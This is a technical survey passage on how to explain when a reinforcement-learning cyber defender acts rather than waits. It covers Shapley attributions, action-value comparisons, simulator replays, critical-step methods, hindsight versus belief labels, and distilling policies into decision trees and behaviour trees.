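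The same alert can get a positive score for an action and a negative score for the value estimate. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) found this pattern in the code-breaking game Mastermind. A clue that helped determine the next guess got a positive score for the guess but a negative one for the value estimate, because a different clue would have ruled out more codes. Similarly, a severe alert may make a network defender more likely to block while lowering its value estimate, because an intrusion means losses ahead. An operator who mistook value scores for reasons to act would conclude that the alert had made the block less likely.

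Beechey and colleagues score an input's effect on the result by hiding the input only in the situation they want to explain and leaving it visible everywhere else. This explains timing better than hiding the input for a whole episode. Suppose that without a certain alert the gateway defender would wait one step, then act with full information. If the loudest attacker was already inside, the alert let the defender act one step sooner, which saved 9 points.

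Foley and colleagues measured total reward in their ablation. They describe the Shapley values as explaining the network's outputs, but a figure caption refers to the reward. The ablation and Shapley rankings may therefore explain different quantities, which limits how far either can confirm the other.

### What counts as a missing alert

A neural network needs a value for every input, so researchers have to decide how to represent a missing one. If zeros in the access bits mean "no access", setting those bits to zero would falsely indicate that every machine is safe, which could do more harm than providing no information.

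SHAP replaces the missing inputs with values drawn from other observations, as though the inputs were independent. This can produce combinations that never occur, and the network's response to them may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over situations that match the known inputs and that the agent actually meets. But this can give credit to an input that the policy ignores. In one of their examples, a car follows the arrows on road signs that also show distances. On its usual route, signs with a right arrow always show 10 miles and signs with a left arrow always show 2 miles. Since the distance alone reveals the turn, the arrow and the distance get equal scores, even if the car uses only the arrow. Alerts and failed logins that tend to rise together would cause the same problem.

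The scores also depend on the baseline, which is the starting point for the comparison. In the two-alert example, the baseline was a probability of 0.02 and the scores added up to 0.88. If the baseline were the defender's average over many intrusions, say 0.40, the scores would add up to only 0.50. An operator who asks why the defender didn't act ten minutes earlier would want the observation from that time as the baseline, because the scores would then add up to the change since then.

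Saulières describes how researchers calculate Shapley values for every state in one or more episodes to see which inputs matter to a policy overall. A plain average of these scores can be useless. Beechey and colleagues prove that, if the baseline is the policy's own average behaviour, each input's scores for an action average exactly zero over the states the policy visits. Analysts therefore have to average the sizes of the scores, ignoring their signs, or select particular states, such as those just before a block.

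### Evidence that builds up over many steps

Some networks have a memory that carries information forward from earlier steps. According to *TimeSHAP* (2020), an explanation that covers only the current input gives the whole past a single score. TimeSHAP therefore also hides past time-steps and scores each one. Scoring every input at every step separately would take a number of combinations that doubles with each extra value, according to *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023). Three counts over eight steps make 24 values, which have more than 16 million combinations. TimeSHAP saves computation by treating whole steps or whole inputs as units and by splitting up long histories.

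Even a full set of scores can leave out what an operator wants to know about timing. Suppose the gateway defender's threshold for acting is 0.75, and it receives eight mildly suspicious readings in a row, each twice as likely during an intrusion as without one. Its belief that there is an intrusion starts at 0 and reaches 0.73 after the seventh reading and 0.85 after the eighth, so it acts at that point. The table divides the credit for acting among the readings. A neutral baseline replaces a missing reading with one that carries no evidence, and a quiet baseline replaces it with one that is half as likely during an intrusion as without one.

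| Reading | Ablation, neutral baseline | Shapley value, neutral baseline | Shapley value, quiet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Second and third, each | 0 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Fourth to eighth, each | 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Total, before rounding | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ablation gives five readings full credit for the same action. It gives the first three no credit, because the defender would still have acted without any one of them. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reports this second problem in forecasting, where testing inputs one at a time gives too little credit to those that can substitute for each other. Its method instead calculates a Shapley value for each input at each time-step.

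The Shapley values in the table add up correctly, but they change with the baseline. They also give the fourth and eighth readings the same score, although the defender waited at the fourth. The formula averages over every order of the readings, including those in which the eighth comes first, so it discards the sequence that determined when the defender acted. The scores therefore don't show that the defender acted because its belief first passed 0.75 at the eighth reading.

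Explaining every step and comparing the results is one way to recover the sequence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) does this for intensive-care patients, with scores for each intermediate prediction as well as the last. For a defender, comparing the explanations at the seventh and eighth readings would show what had changed. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (2022) proposes tracking the credit given to each input over time, so that the credit assigned so far and the credit still to be assigned always add up to the same total. Both methods explain predictions, so neither measures whether acting at another step would have changed the outcome.

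### A readable rule that waits four steps

Foley and colleagues' complete defence has one specialist for B-line, another for Meander, and a controller that chooses between them. The controller follows a readable rule that they wrote, so its choice can be explained without attribution. Choosing the wrong specialist can lead to a much worse score. For example, the compressed-input defender trained against B-line scored −13 against B-line and −270 against Meander.

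The rule relies on a difference in how the two attackers explore, which Foley and colleagues confirmed by recording the attackers' moves in the simulator. The controller waits four steps. If the attacker has scanned two different machines by then, the controller identifies it as Meander, and otherwise it assumes B-line. B-line needs at least three moves to gain access to a new machine, so the fourth step is the earliest at which the defender can receive an unambiguous sign of the intrusion, which explains the length of the wait.

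Over 1,000 test episodes, the rule identified the attacker correctly every time. An earlier controller, trained by reinforcement learning, was right 76.8% of the time against B-line and never against Meander. A simpler learning method that kept a separate tally for each four-step history also reached 100%, so the task can be learned.

Reward improved less than one would expect from these percentages. With the same two specialists over 100 steps, the rule averaged −17.3 against Meander, compared with −21.2 for the earlier controller. Against B-line, the two scored almost the same. The rule also depends on the attackers' fixed scripts. An attacker like Meander could evade it by scanning its second machine a little later, and the rule cannot distinguish B-line from an inactive attacker.

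### Testing the story behind a score

A high score shows that an input affected the network's output in some way. People often also infer what the agent has learned, but Atrey and colleagues object that this inference is rarely tested. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of these claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

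Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. A saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when the researchers moved the tunnel sideways, the strength of the highlighting varied with the tunnel's position.

In Amidar, a maze game, saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways, and the agent's performance fell by different amounts while the highlighting hardly changed. They also found no meaningful relationship between how strongly enemies were highlighted and their distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed to be highlighted more. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them.

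The Breakout map could still have been accurate. If the agent had learned to use tunnels on only one side of the screen, the highlighting might well depend on position. But then the explanation that the agent aims at tunnels in general would be wrong.

The objection is somewhat weaker for cyber defenders because their inputs have fixed meanings. The access bits for a server always refer to access to that server, whereas an analyst has to guess whether a bright patch of pixels represents a tunnel. Even if a server's access bits mattered to a decision, the analyst still has to test whether the defender has learned to protect that server.

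Beechey and colleagues largely accept this for Shapley values, which they say do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, they found that unopened squares hiding mines had negative scores for the result. They suspected that observing these squares made the agent more likely to open them, and scores for opening each square supported the idea. This check was better than none, but it was a second attribution rather than a change to the game.

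To test a network defender, a researcher could delay the break-in by five steps, or move it to another server, and see whether the defender's response changes accordingly. Foley and colleagues' ablation is also an intervention, but it changed only the defender's information, not the attack, so it could not show how the defender would respond to a different attack.

### Recent work on cyber defenders

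*Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) studies a defender for networks of connected vehicles that receives separate beliefs about whether the attacker is probing, attacking or evading detection. Shapley estimates over 80 test cases suggest that belief in an attack makes the defender more likely to respond, while belief in evasion discourages it from escalating too early.

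The paper concludes that the defender responds gradually rather than at a threshold, because the scores rise smoothly with the belief. This doesn't follow, because the scores explain logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into action probabilities, and a smooth change in a logit can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. For example, the gateway defender's blurred threshold has a smooth logit, but a small rise in belief moves the defender from almost always waiting to almost always acting. The scores are also puzzlingly large. One is printed as −252,899, although a difference of 10 between two logits is enough to make one action about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

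*DeepXplain* (2026) proposes to attribute each defensive decision to parts of a graph of system activity, stages of the attack and individual inputs. It also feeds these explanations back into training, so that the policy learns to rely on the evidence they identify. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses explanation signals to help decide whether an action may proceed. Either design might make a defender's behavior easier to understand. But if training rewards a policy for matching its explanations, a later match is weak evidence that the explanations are true. Researchers would still need to change the attack and check whether the defender responds as the explanations predict.

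## Why did the agent act now rather than earlier or later?

In the worked example with two suspicious readings, the gateway defender waited at a belief of 0.17 and acted 30 seconds later at 0.81, because its threshold was 0.75. An operator who understands this can still ask whether waiting one more step would have been better. The answer depends on the reward the defender could expect from acting and from waiting, both at the step where it acted and at the steps just before and after.

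### Acting now or waiting one step

The action value, written Q, is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For timing, the comparison is

advantage of acting now = Q(act) − Q(wait one step)

In the second term, the defender waits one step, receives a new reading and then follows its policy, which may mean acting or waiting longer. The defender had good reason not to act earlier if the advantage was negative one step ago, and it has good reason not to wait if the advantage is positive now.

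Suppose every reading in the example is either suspicious (20 times as likely during an intrusion as without one) or quiet (half as likely). Then about 51% of readings are suspicious during an intrusion and 2.6% otherwise. The rewards are those for the loudest attacker, so a false alarm earns nothing and ends the episode. In this episode, the intruder was already inside at step 1, and a third suspicious reading would have followed the second.

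| When the defender acts | Belief | Expected reward for acting | Expected reward for waiting | Reward in this episode, from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (one step early) | 0.17 | 2.1 | 57 | 12.5 |
| Step 2 (on time) | 0.81 | 10.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| Step 3 (one step late) | 0.99 | 12.4 | 3.5 | −5.5 |

The expected rewards for acting and waiting are each counted from the step being considered. At step 1, acting would have scored about 55 points less than waiting on average, because with the agent's belief at that step, there is no intruder in five cases out of six and the block would end a healthy service. At step 2, acting was about 2 points better than waiting. At step 3, it would have been 9 points better, but the intruder would already have had another 30 seconds.

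A lead of 2 points means the decision to block was close, which an operator can't see from the threshold alone. The same calculation gives a break-even belief of about 0.78, so a threshold of 0.75 is slightly too low for these readings.

Waiting at step 2 is valuable mostly because the next reading might be quiet, in which case the belief would fall to 0.68 and the defender would hold off. If the defender had to block at step 3 whatever it saw, waiting would be worth only about 3 points instead of 7.9. Decision theorists call this difference of nearly 5 points the value of information, which is how much a decision improves, on average, when an observation comes first. The delay loses about 7 points, which is more than the information is worth.

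The three options rank differently in the last column of the table. With the intruder inside from the start, acting at step 1 would have earned the most, so an operator who looked only at the outcome would conclude that the defender acted late.

### Where the values come from

Some agents calculate action values themselves. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q for every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Subtracting one estimate from another faithfully explains the choice because the agent used those same estimates to make it.

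PPO, the algorithm that Hammar and Stadler compared with their threshold method, uses two networks. One outputs the action probabilities, and the other estimates only how much reward to expect from the current situation. To compare acting with waiting, a researcher has to simulate one step of each and apply the second network to the results. That network helps train the policy but plays no part in its decisions, and Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, point out that developers sometimes don't release it. The difference between the two estimates is therefore a forecast of what acting would achieve, which a PPO defender doesn't use to choose its action.

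Either kind of estimate can be wrong, particularly for an attack unlike those in training. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds that value networks tend to give similar outputs for consecutive states, which makes the steps hard to tell apart. In the example, the decision at step 2 depends on a difference of 2 points, while the value of waiting at step 1 was 57. An estimate accurate enough to train a good policy may be too coarse to explain that decision.

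A researcher can compare acting with waiting by replaying the episode, without relying on the agent's own estimates. The researcher saves the simulator's complete state at the step in question, forces the defender to wait, and lets the policy continue to the end. The researcher then restores the saved state, forces the defender to act, and lets the policy continue again. Both versions need many runs because customers and attackers behave partly at random.

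The comparison is much more precise if both halves use the same random inputs, so that the same customers log in at the same moments. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) measured the benefit in a simulated chemical plant. Shared random inputs cut the variance of the differences between actions to 14% of its usual size in one set of incidents and 22% in another. However, a replay needs a simulator, and its answer is only as accurate as the simulation of the attacker and customers.

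Action values can also show how an agent formed a habit during training. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) recorded how Q-values changed as agents learned in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of intrusions that spread from machine to machine. It also tracked each agent's prediction errors and its shift from exploring the network to exploiting it. These records can show when an agent settles on one tactic too early or repeats trivial connections because they earn reward. In large networks, agents learned less well with a common technique that replays surprising experiences more often.

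The agents in this study are attackers. Goel and colleagues expect the approach to extend to defenders that contain or deceive an intruder, but they did not test this. A history of a defender's Q-values would explain how it came to prefer blocking in general, but the operator would still need the Q-values at the step of the block to explain why it blocked then.

### What the defender gave up

An advantage of 2 points is hard to interpret without knowing what the points stand for. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of the reward separate. Saulières describes methods that express the reward as a weighted sum of interpretable components, so that people can see how much each one matters. For the gateway defender at step 2, the expected rewards divide as follows:

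| Option at step 2 | Service | Losses from intrusion | Reward for stopping an intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait one step | 17 | −21 | 12 | 8 |

The defender gave up 17 points of expected service to avoid 21 points of expected damage. Most of that service comes from the possibility that the alerts were harmless and the gateway could have stayed open for a long time. The table also makes it easy to question the designers' values. If they had valued service 20% more, waiting would have scored higher on the same evidence.

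The earlier methods based on future outcomes can supplement this table. A forecast for each coming step would show when the 17 and 21 points arrive, and a comparison with the same policy acting two steps later would show how they change with a longer delay. These forecasts all depend on the policy's later behaviour. If the defender responded badly to the next reading, waiting would be worth less, which might make it right to act now.

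A decomposition can contain only what the designers put into the reward. The reward formula in CAGE Challenge 2 has one term for the loss of ordinary machines and another for the disruption of the operational server, so a decomposition could separate the two. It couldn't show that a response annoyed customers, because the formula has no term for them.

### Finding the steps that mattered

An operator reviewing an incident can't examine every decision in a long episode. Some methods therefore search for critical steps, where a different action would have noticeably changed the outcome.

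An early example is *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which trains an interpretable model on recorded episodes to predict the final reward from an episode's steps. The structure of the fitted model indicates which steps the prediction depends on. Yu and colleagues object that the result describes a whole collection of episodes, which is too broad for debugging a single run. Cheng and colleagues say the method also struggles with long episodes.

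Yu and colleagues designed AIRS for security applications, and it explains one episode at a time. It works as follows:

1. Collect many episodes, each with its sequence of states and its final reward.
2. Pass the states through a recurrent network, which carries information forward, so that the code for each step also reflects what came before it.
3. Use one network to turn each code into a weight and another to turn it into a number.
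4. Multiply the weight by the number at every step, add up the products and a constant, and train all the networks to match the final reward.
5. Rank the steps by the size of their weights, after discarding steps whose states hardly correlate with the reward.

An extra term in the training encourages similar episodes to receive similar weights, which makes the explanations more stable. A step's weight is better understood as how sensitive the prediction is to that step than as how much the step contributes. For example, a step with a weight of 5 and a number of 0.1 ranks above one with a weight of 1 and a number of 2, even though the first adds 0.5 to the predicted reward and the second adds 2.

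To test the ranking, Yu and colleagues replaced the action at the chosen step with a random one and measured the change in final reward. They divided this by the change from randomising a step picked at random:

relative reward difference = |change at the chosen step| / |change at a random step|

A value of 1 means the method did no better than chance. In long episodes, the test randomised a block of steps covering 5% of the episode. It used 500 episodes for each application and was repeated ten times. AIRS scored highest in all five settings: self-driving, disguising malware, dishonest cryptocurrency mining, and two CyberBattleSim networks. Its lead was small in the network with a random layout.

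The network agent in these tests is again an attacker, moving from one compromised machine to the next. Yu and colleagues still used the method to find two bugs in the reward function of the simulator, CyberBattleSim, and Microsoft's security team acknowledged them. Such bugs matter for defence too, because a defender trained on a faulty reward could learn to act at the wrong time.

StateMask trains a second agent, the mask, to decide at each step whether to let the original agent act. If the mask intervenes, a different, randomly chosen action replaces the agent's choice. The mask learns to intervene in at least a set share of steps while keeping the average total reward as close as possible to the original agent's. The critical steps are those where the mask usually lets the agent act, because random actions there would change the result.

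Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games, including Pong, Connect 4 and StarCraft II. The masked agents' average reward differed from the original by 5.2% on average and 15% at worst. They then replayed 500 episodes of each game, using random actions during the stretch each method rated most critical. The reward changed more with StateMask's choices than with those of EDGE or two value-based methods. This test favours StateMask somewhat, since its training also replaces actions with random ones.

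Another test used the explanations to attack the agents. Disrupting the 10% of steps that StateMask ranked highest cut the Pong agent's winning rate by 85 percentage points, compared with 63 for EDGE. In Connect 4 the results were similar, at 35 and 33 points. Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's highlighted steps best matched their intuition about a simulated football game. StateMask received 71% of the votes for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one, although these votes measure how plausible the explanations seem to people rather than how faithfully they reflect the agent's decision-making.

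Both methods would need to change before they could explain the timing of a network defender's actions. With 145 actions to choose from, a random replacement may change the type of response and the machine it targets, as well as the timing. If the defender restored a server and the replacement restored a laptop, the loss would show that restoring the server mattered, but not that it had to happen at that moment. Replacing the action with "do nothing" and then letting the policy continue would isolate the effect of delay.

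A deeper problem is that a well-timed action often comes at a step that is not critical in this sense. In the gateway example, blocking on a quiet day, at a belief of 0.01, would lose about 72 points, and blocking after the first suspicious reading would lose 55. Waiting at step 2, where the defender blocked, would have lost only 2. A method that ranks steps by how much the other option loses would therefore rank forty minutes of uneventful waiting first and the block last.

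That ranking would be correct, but it would not explain why the agent acted now. A good defender acts soon after acting becomes better than waiting, when the difference is often still small. The explanation has to show where the advantage of acting over waiting changes sign, which the size of the advantage at one step can't show. Critical steps are more useful for questions such as which mistake in a long incident did the most harm.

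### Charging for each intervention

Another approach is to train the agent to act only when acting is clearly worthwhile. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent the option of letting a default policy choose the action. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.) The agent receives a fixed penalty whenever it chooses its own action instead, so each departure from the default marks a moment when it expected its own choice to be worth the penalty.

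Their "lazy-gap" measures this expected benefit:

lazy-gap = value of the best action − average value of the default policy's action

Both values include the agent's future charges. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best policy takes control when the gap is larger than the charge and otherwise leaves the decision to the default. They also show how to find the charge above which the agent would never act. For a network defender, the natural default is to do nothing, so the gap is the difference in value between responding and waiting.

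In one small test, an agent crosses rivers on slippery bridges and loses 100 points if it falls in. The default policy is perfect on land but random on the bridges, and the agent learns to take control only there. In another test, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. As the penalty for intervening rises, the agent intervenes less, until it does so mainly at the passages between rooms and near the goal.

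Jacq and colleagues then trained agents on Atari games with a random default policy. In Breakout, the agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while aiming and let the random policy act once the ball was rolling. In Gravitar, an agent that took control less than 10% of the time scored almost as high as an ordinary agent, although the scores are averages over only three training runs. The researchers judged the timing by comparing selected frames with their own understanding of the game.

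In the earlier task with the key and the treasure, only the lazy-gap singled out the key, the doors and the treasure. Two simpler measures were less selective. The difference between the best and second-best actions highlighted every step on the route to the treasure, and the difference between the best and worst actions mostly reflected how near the treasure was. Jacq and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which moments mattered but does not answer "why" questions.

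A penalty for acting would not change when the gateway defender blocks. That defender always acts eventually, has only one measure to take, and does not discount later rewards. The penalty is therefore the same whether it blocks now or in ten minutes, and cancels out when the two choices are compared.

The idea suits CAGE Challenge 2 better. A defender there can respond many times or not at all, so a penalty for each response would discourage those that achieve little. The simulator already does this in a limited way, with a 1-point penalty for "restore". But adding a penalty changes the policy it is meant to clarify. A defender that loses 2 points for each response would tolerate some intrusions that the original defender would remove, so its interventions would explain its own behaviour rather than the original defender's.

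### When a replay uses the hidden truth

In the example episode, acting one step earlier would have earned 9 more points, even though it was a bad decision given the evidence available at the time. A replay gives this kind of misleading result whenever it keeps the intruder in its true location. *Gather or Act?* shows how often this happens across a large set of response decisions.

The study uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. If one group of sensor readings stops changing, either the network link that carries them has failed or the module that digitises them has frozen. Both faults look the same to the operator and have the same effect on the plant, which may drift towards an emergency shutdown. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes and replacing the module about an hour, so the wrong repair wastes a lot of time. Tracing the link takes two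 minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani collected 9,908 decision points from 1,990 simulated incidents. Each decision point had between 4 and 35 candidate actions, including repairs, tests, waiting and calling an operator. The simulator tried every candidate four times from the same saved situation and followed each trial for up to three hours, while a fixed set of rules handled later decisions. An emergency shutdown added 100 penalty points, a repair 2 and a trace 0.2.

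The first set of labels recorded each action's average cost over runs that all had the true fault. By these "hindsight labels", gathering evidence was the best choice in only 1.1% of decisions in a set with a natural mix of incidents, and in 1.3% in a "stress set" with more of the difficult cases. When every run has the true fault, the right repair is usually among the candidates and always works, so a test can add little except delay.

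The second set, "belief labels", took account of what the defender did not know. For every incident involving the link or the module, Mohammadi Ruzbahani ran a twin simulation with the other fault, the same random inputs and the same past actions by the defender. The cost of each candidate was then

belief cost = P(true fault) × cost with the true fault + P(other fault) × cost with the other fault

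where both probabilities depend on everything the defender had observed. The change had a large effect on these ambiguous decisions:

| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering best, hindsight labels | Gathering best, belief labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress set, backup channel available | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, no backup channel | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Switching to a backup channel, a second route for the sensor readings, carries little penalty and can help with either fault, so a test is less valuable when a backup channel exists. Nearly all of the useful tests traced the suspect link. The action that looked best in hindsight was not the best given the evidence the defender had in 29% of ambiguous decisions in the natural set and 34% in the stress set.

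The gateway example works the same way. If the intruder is inside at step 1, acting earns 12.5 points and waiting loses 14 on average. If there is no intruder, acting earns nothing and waiting earns about 72. Weighting the two cases by 0.17 and 0.83 gives the 2.1 and 57 points in the table. If a replay included only the first case, blocking the gateway on a single weak alert would look better than waiting.

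In the plant, testing and waiting are separate options, and the error falls mainly on tests. Hindsight labels even made waiting look slightly better than belief labels did. On the gateway, however, waiting is the only way to get the next reading, so a replay that uses the truth undervalues waiting during an intrusion. During a quiet period, it overvalues waiting because waiting then looks free of risk.

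Hindsight labels can still be useful for training. Mohammadi Ruzbahani proves that, averaged over many situations with the same evidence, they give the same result as belief labels, provided that the probabilities are right and the twin is a fair counterpart. Individual hindsight labels are much noisier, though. If the two faults are equally likely and a repair loses 2 points when it is right and 100 when it is wrong, each hindsight label is either 2 or 100, while the belief label is always 51. A training algorithm can average out this noise, but an explanation of one decision can't, because it has only one label.

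The noise also affected learning. Mohammadi Ruzbahani trained the same kind of decision rule on each set of labels and measured its regret, which is how much worse its actions were than the best available ones. On new incidents from the stress set, the rule trained on belief labels had 11% less regret, and 27% less in ambiguous decisions without a backup channel. In the natural set, the difference was small and could have been due to chance.

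The probabilities did not have to be exact, since giving the evidence half or twice its proper weight did no measurable harm overall. But treating the more likely fault as certain produced a worse trained rule than using hindsight labels, at least when the rules were scored with belief labels. An explanation that reports only the most probable cause may therefore leave out the reason for waiting.

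A readable threshold rule handled the timing well, and most of its loss came from its fixed choice of repair. The rule traced the link when neither fault's probability reached a threshold (0.80 in the natural set and 0.75 in the stress set), and otherwise acted on the more likely fault. On the stress set, its regret was 2.98 points per decision, against 1.75 for the trained rule. When the threshold was used only to decide whether to gather evidence, and the trained rule picked the specific action, regret fell to 1.88, which was not statistically different from the trained rule's. This comparison used probabilities that a real defender would have to estimate.

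The value of gathering evidence also depends on how well later actions use it. The fixed rules that took over after the first action ignored operators' reports, so calling an operator was never the best choice, even though the operator named the right fault 85% of the time. Likewise, if a network defender's policy doesn't use the next reading well, a replay will show little benefit in waiting for it, even if the reading is informative.

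*Gather or Act?* studies equipment faults and process disturbances, not attacks. The rules it trains are not reinforcement-learning agents. They learn from simulated examples to predict the loss from each action, then pick the action with the lowest predicted loss. Mohammadi Ruzbahani expects the problem with hindsight to carry over to security incidents, since a responder also has to choose between investigating and acting before the cause is clear. The probabilities are harder to carry over because an attacker, unlike a broken link, can forge evidence. A comparison weighted by probabilities distorted in this way would misjudge the value of waiting even if every replay were accurate.

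## Can a neural-network defender be made readable?

A replay can show that blocking the gateway was about 2 points better than waiting, but it covers only one decision at a time and doesn't make the neural network readable. An operator relying on a defender for months would rather read its rule in advance. For the gateway, that rule is a threshold. For larger problems, researchers have copied networks into decision trees, placed them inside a readable structure, or changed their training so that the networks rely on evidence a person can inspect.

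### Copying the network into a tree

A decision tree is a natural surrogate for the network because a person can follow its yes-or-no tests from top to bottom. The simplest way to build one is to record what the network does in many situations and fit a tree to the records. But when the tree runs by itself, it may block one step later than the network would have. The intruder may then reach machines that it never reached in the recordings, so the tree has no examples to go by.

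VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018 in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by letting the tree make its mistakes during training. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, build on the same loop:

1. Run the trained network in the simulator and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
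2. Give each situation a weight that reflects how much a wrong action could lose there.
3. Fit a tree to the weighted records.
4. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in every situation the tree reaches.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that earns the most reward.

In Kohler and colleagues' version, the weight comes from the network's own action values:

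weight = average value of the available actions − value of the worst action

For a defender that can only act or wait, this is half the gap between the two. At the gateway, the gap is about 72 points on a quiet day but was only 2.2 points at the step where the defender blocked in the worked example. A quiet step therefore counts about 33 times as much as that blocking step, and there are far more quiet steps.

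The resulting tree should be very reliable about not blocking on a quiet day, but it may act a step early or late when an attack comes. This is a sensible way to protect the reward, but an operator who reads the tree to learn why the defender acted at this step and not the next is relying on the part that training fitted least carefully.

The weighting may matter less in practice than in theory. Kohler and colleagues compared trees fitted with and without it and found no clear difference, although Bastani and colleagues had reported that it produced smaller trees on their version of the video game Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that the results could differ because of poor value estimates, the kind of tests their own trees use, or how they limit a tree's size.

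Their own method, INTERPRETER, usually fits ten decision trees, adding 10,000 recorded steps each time, and converts the best one into a short Python program. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks at controlling two simulated robots but failed with two others. None of the tasks involved network defence.

### Giving the tree a memory

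In the worked example, the gateway defender waited after the first suspicious reading and blocked after a second, equally suspicious one. A decision tree whose only input is the latest reading produces the same action both times, so it either blocks too early or never blocks.

One extra input fixes this example:

- Is the latest reading suspicious?
  - No: wait.
  - Yes: was the previous reading suspicious too?
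    - No: wait.
    - Yes: block.

The tree now reproduces both decisions and gives the operator a short reason for the timing: this was the second suspicious reading in a row. But the tree only approximates the policy. If a long quiet period were followed by a suspicious reading, a quiet one and another suspicious one, the defender's belief would rise to 0.82 and the defender would block, but the tree would wait. Counting suspicious readings over the last few minutes would catch this case but get others wrong. If the tree receives the belief itself, it can copy the policy exactly by testing whether the belief is at least 0.75.

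If the network doesn't calculate a belief, a researcher can calculate one with a separate model and give it to the tree. But the network may track something else, in which case the tree could predict the network's actions well while describing them in terms of a belief the network doesn't use.

Kohler and colleagues add a little history by letting each test compare two inputs, so a tree can measure how far the player has moved since the previous frame. On the Atari games, trees limited to one input per test did much worse. A network defender's tree could similarly check whether severe alerts have risen by more than 50 since the last reading. That test still looks back only one step, so it would miss an intruder who causes a small, steady rise over ten minutes.

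### A tree of what the agent will do next

An analyst who has to approve a defensive measure may care less about the defender's general rule than about what it will do over the next few minutes. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) designed the trees in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* with such an analyst in mind. Each node is a future action rather than a test on the observation.

The method starts from the current state, or from a belief about it if the state is hidden, and simulates many possible futures. After every step, it groups the simulations by the action the policy would take next, and each group becomes a node. To keep the tree small, it can move simulations with rare actions into another group if the loss would be small according to the policy's own values. Each node shows the probability of reaching it, the expected reward, and examples of the situations that lead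 there.

For the gateway defender just after the first suspicious reading, a tree of this kind would begin with "wait". At the next step, the defender has an 11% chance of blocking and an 89% chance of waiting. If it waits, it is certain to wait at the following step too. This example uses the same suspicious and quiet readings as before. An operator would know in advance that a block was possible within 30 seconds and what would trigger it.

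Grouping by action hides how close the defender is to blocking, which matters for timing. Two steps ahead, the defender's belief will be either 0.70 or 0.06, depending on the reading. It waits in both cases, so both fall into the same node. But one more suspicious reading would make it block at 0.70 and not at 0.06. The operator would have to look through the stored examples to see this difference.

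Mern and colleagues tested their trees by making the agent follow them. In a task where the agent decides which cities should receive vaccines first, this lowered the average score from −149.8 to −152.2, a loss of 1.6%. The loss was 23% with LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear formula around the current situation. In a small grid world, following the trees lowered the score by 4.4% in the standard setting, by 8% when the agent's moves succeeded only 70% of the time, and not at all when they always succeeded. Network alerts are noisy too, which suggests that network defence is one of the harder cases.

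Their third task was network defence. An attacker starts on one workstation and tries to reach a data server, and the defender can scan one of four local networks or check and clean individual machines. The tree shows a clear rule for when to wait and when to act. The defender repeatedly scans one local network and cleans a workstation only after a scan has found malware. But Mern and colleagues present the tree as an illustration, and they don't report a score or how often it agrees with the neural network.

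Using the tree to control the defender, as in the other two tasks, would also be risky when attacks are rare. Suppose one intrusion occurs a year, or about one in a million steps. A tree built from 1,000 simulations of ten steps each has roughly a 1% chance of including any intrusion. It would almost always contain only "wait", and a defender confined to it couldn't block during the next five minutes, whatever the alerts showed. Building a new tree at every step would remove most of this danger but would require far more simulation.

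### Fixing the order of the checks

Researchers can leave some decisions to the network and make the structure around it readable, instead of copying the whole network. Behaviour trees, which are common in robotics and computer games, provide such a structure. At each time-step, software runs through the tree from left to right. Some nodes check a condition, others take an action, and each returns success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A "fallback" node tries its branches in order until one succeeds.

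In *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) built a defender of this kind for CAGE Challenge 2. At every step, the defender first checks whether the attacker has changed strategy and, if so, chooses a new defensive strategy. The current strategy then determines what kind of measure to take, and the defender runs the matching branch to place a decoy, investigate, or remove the attacker.

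The researchers found this order with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate trees and keeps the best. To save time, they tested the trees in a simplified game in which a firefighter with a limited view tries to contain a spreading fire. The best tree scored the same as one an expert had designed by hand.

Several nodes contain neural networks. Two networks, one trained against B-line and one against Meander, choose the measures. Another classifies the attacker from the last five observations. A fixed rule places the decoys.

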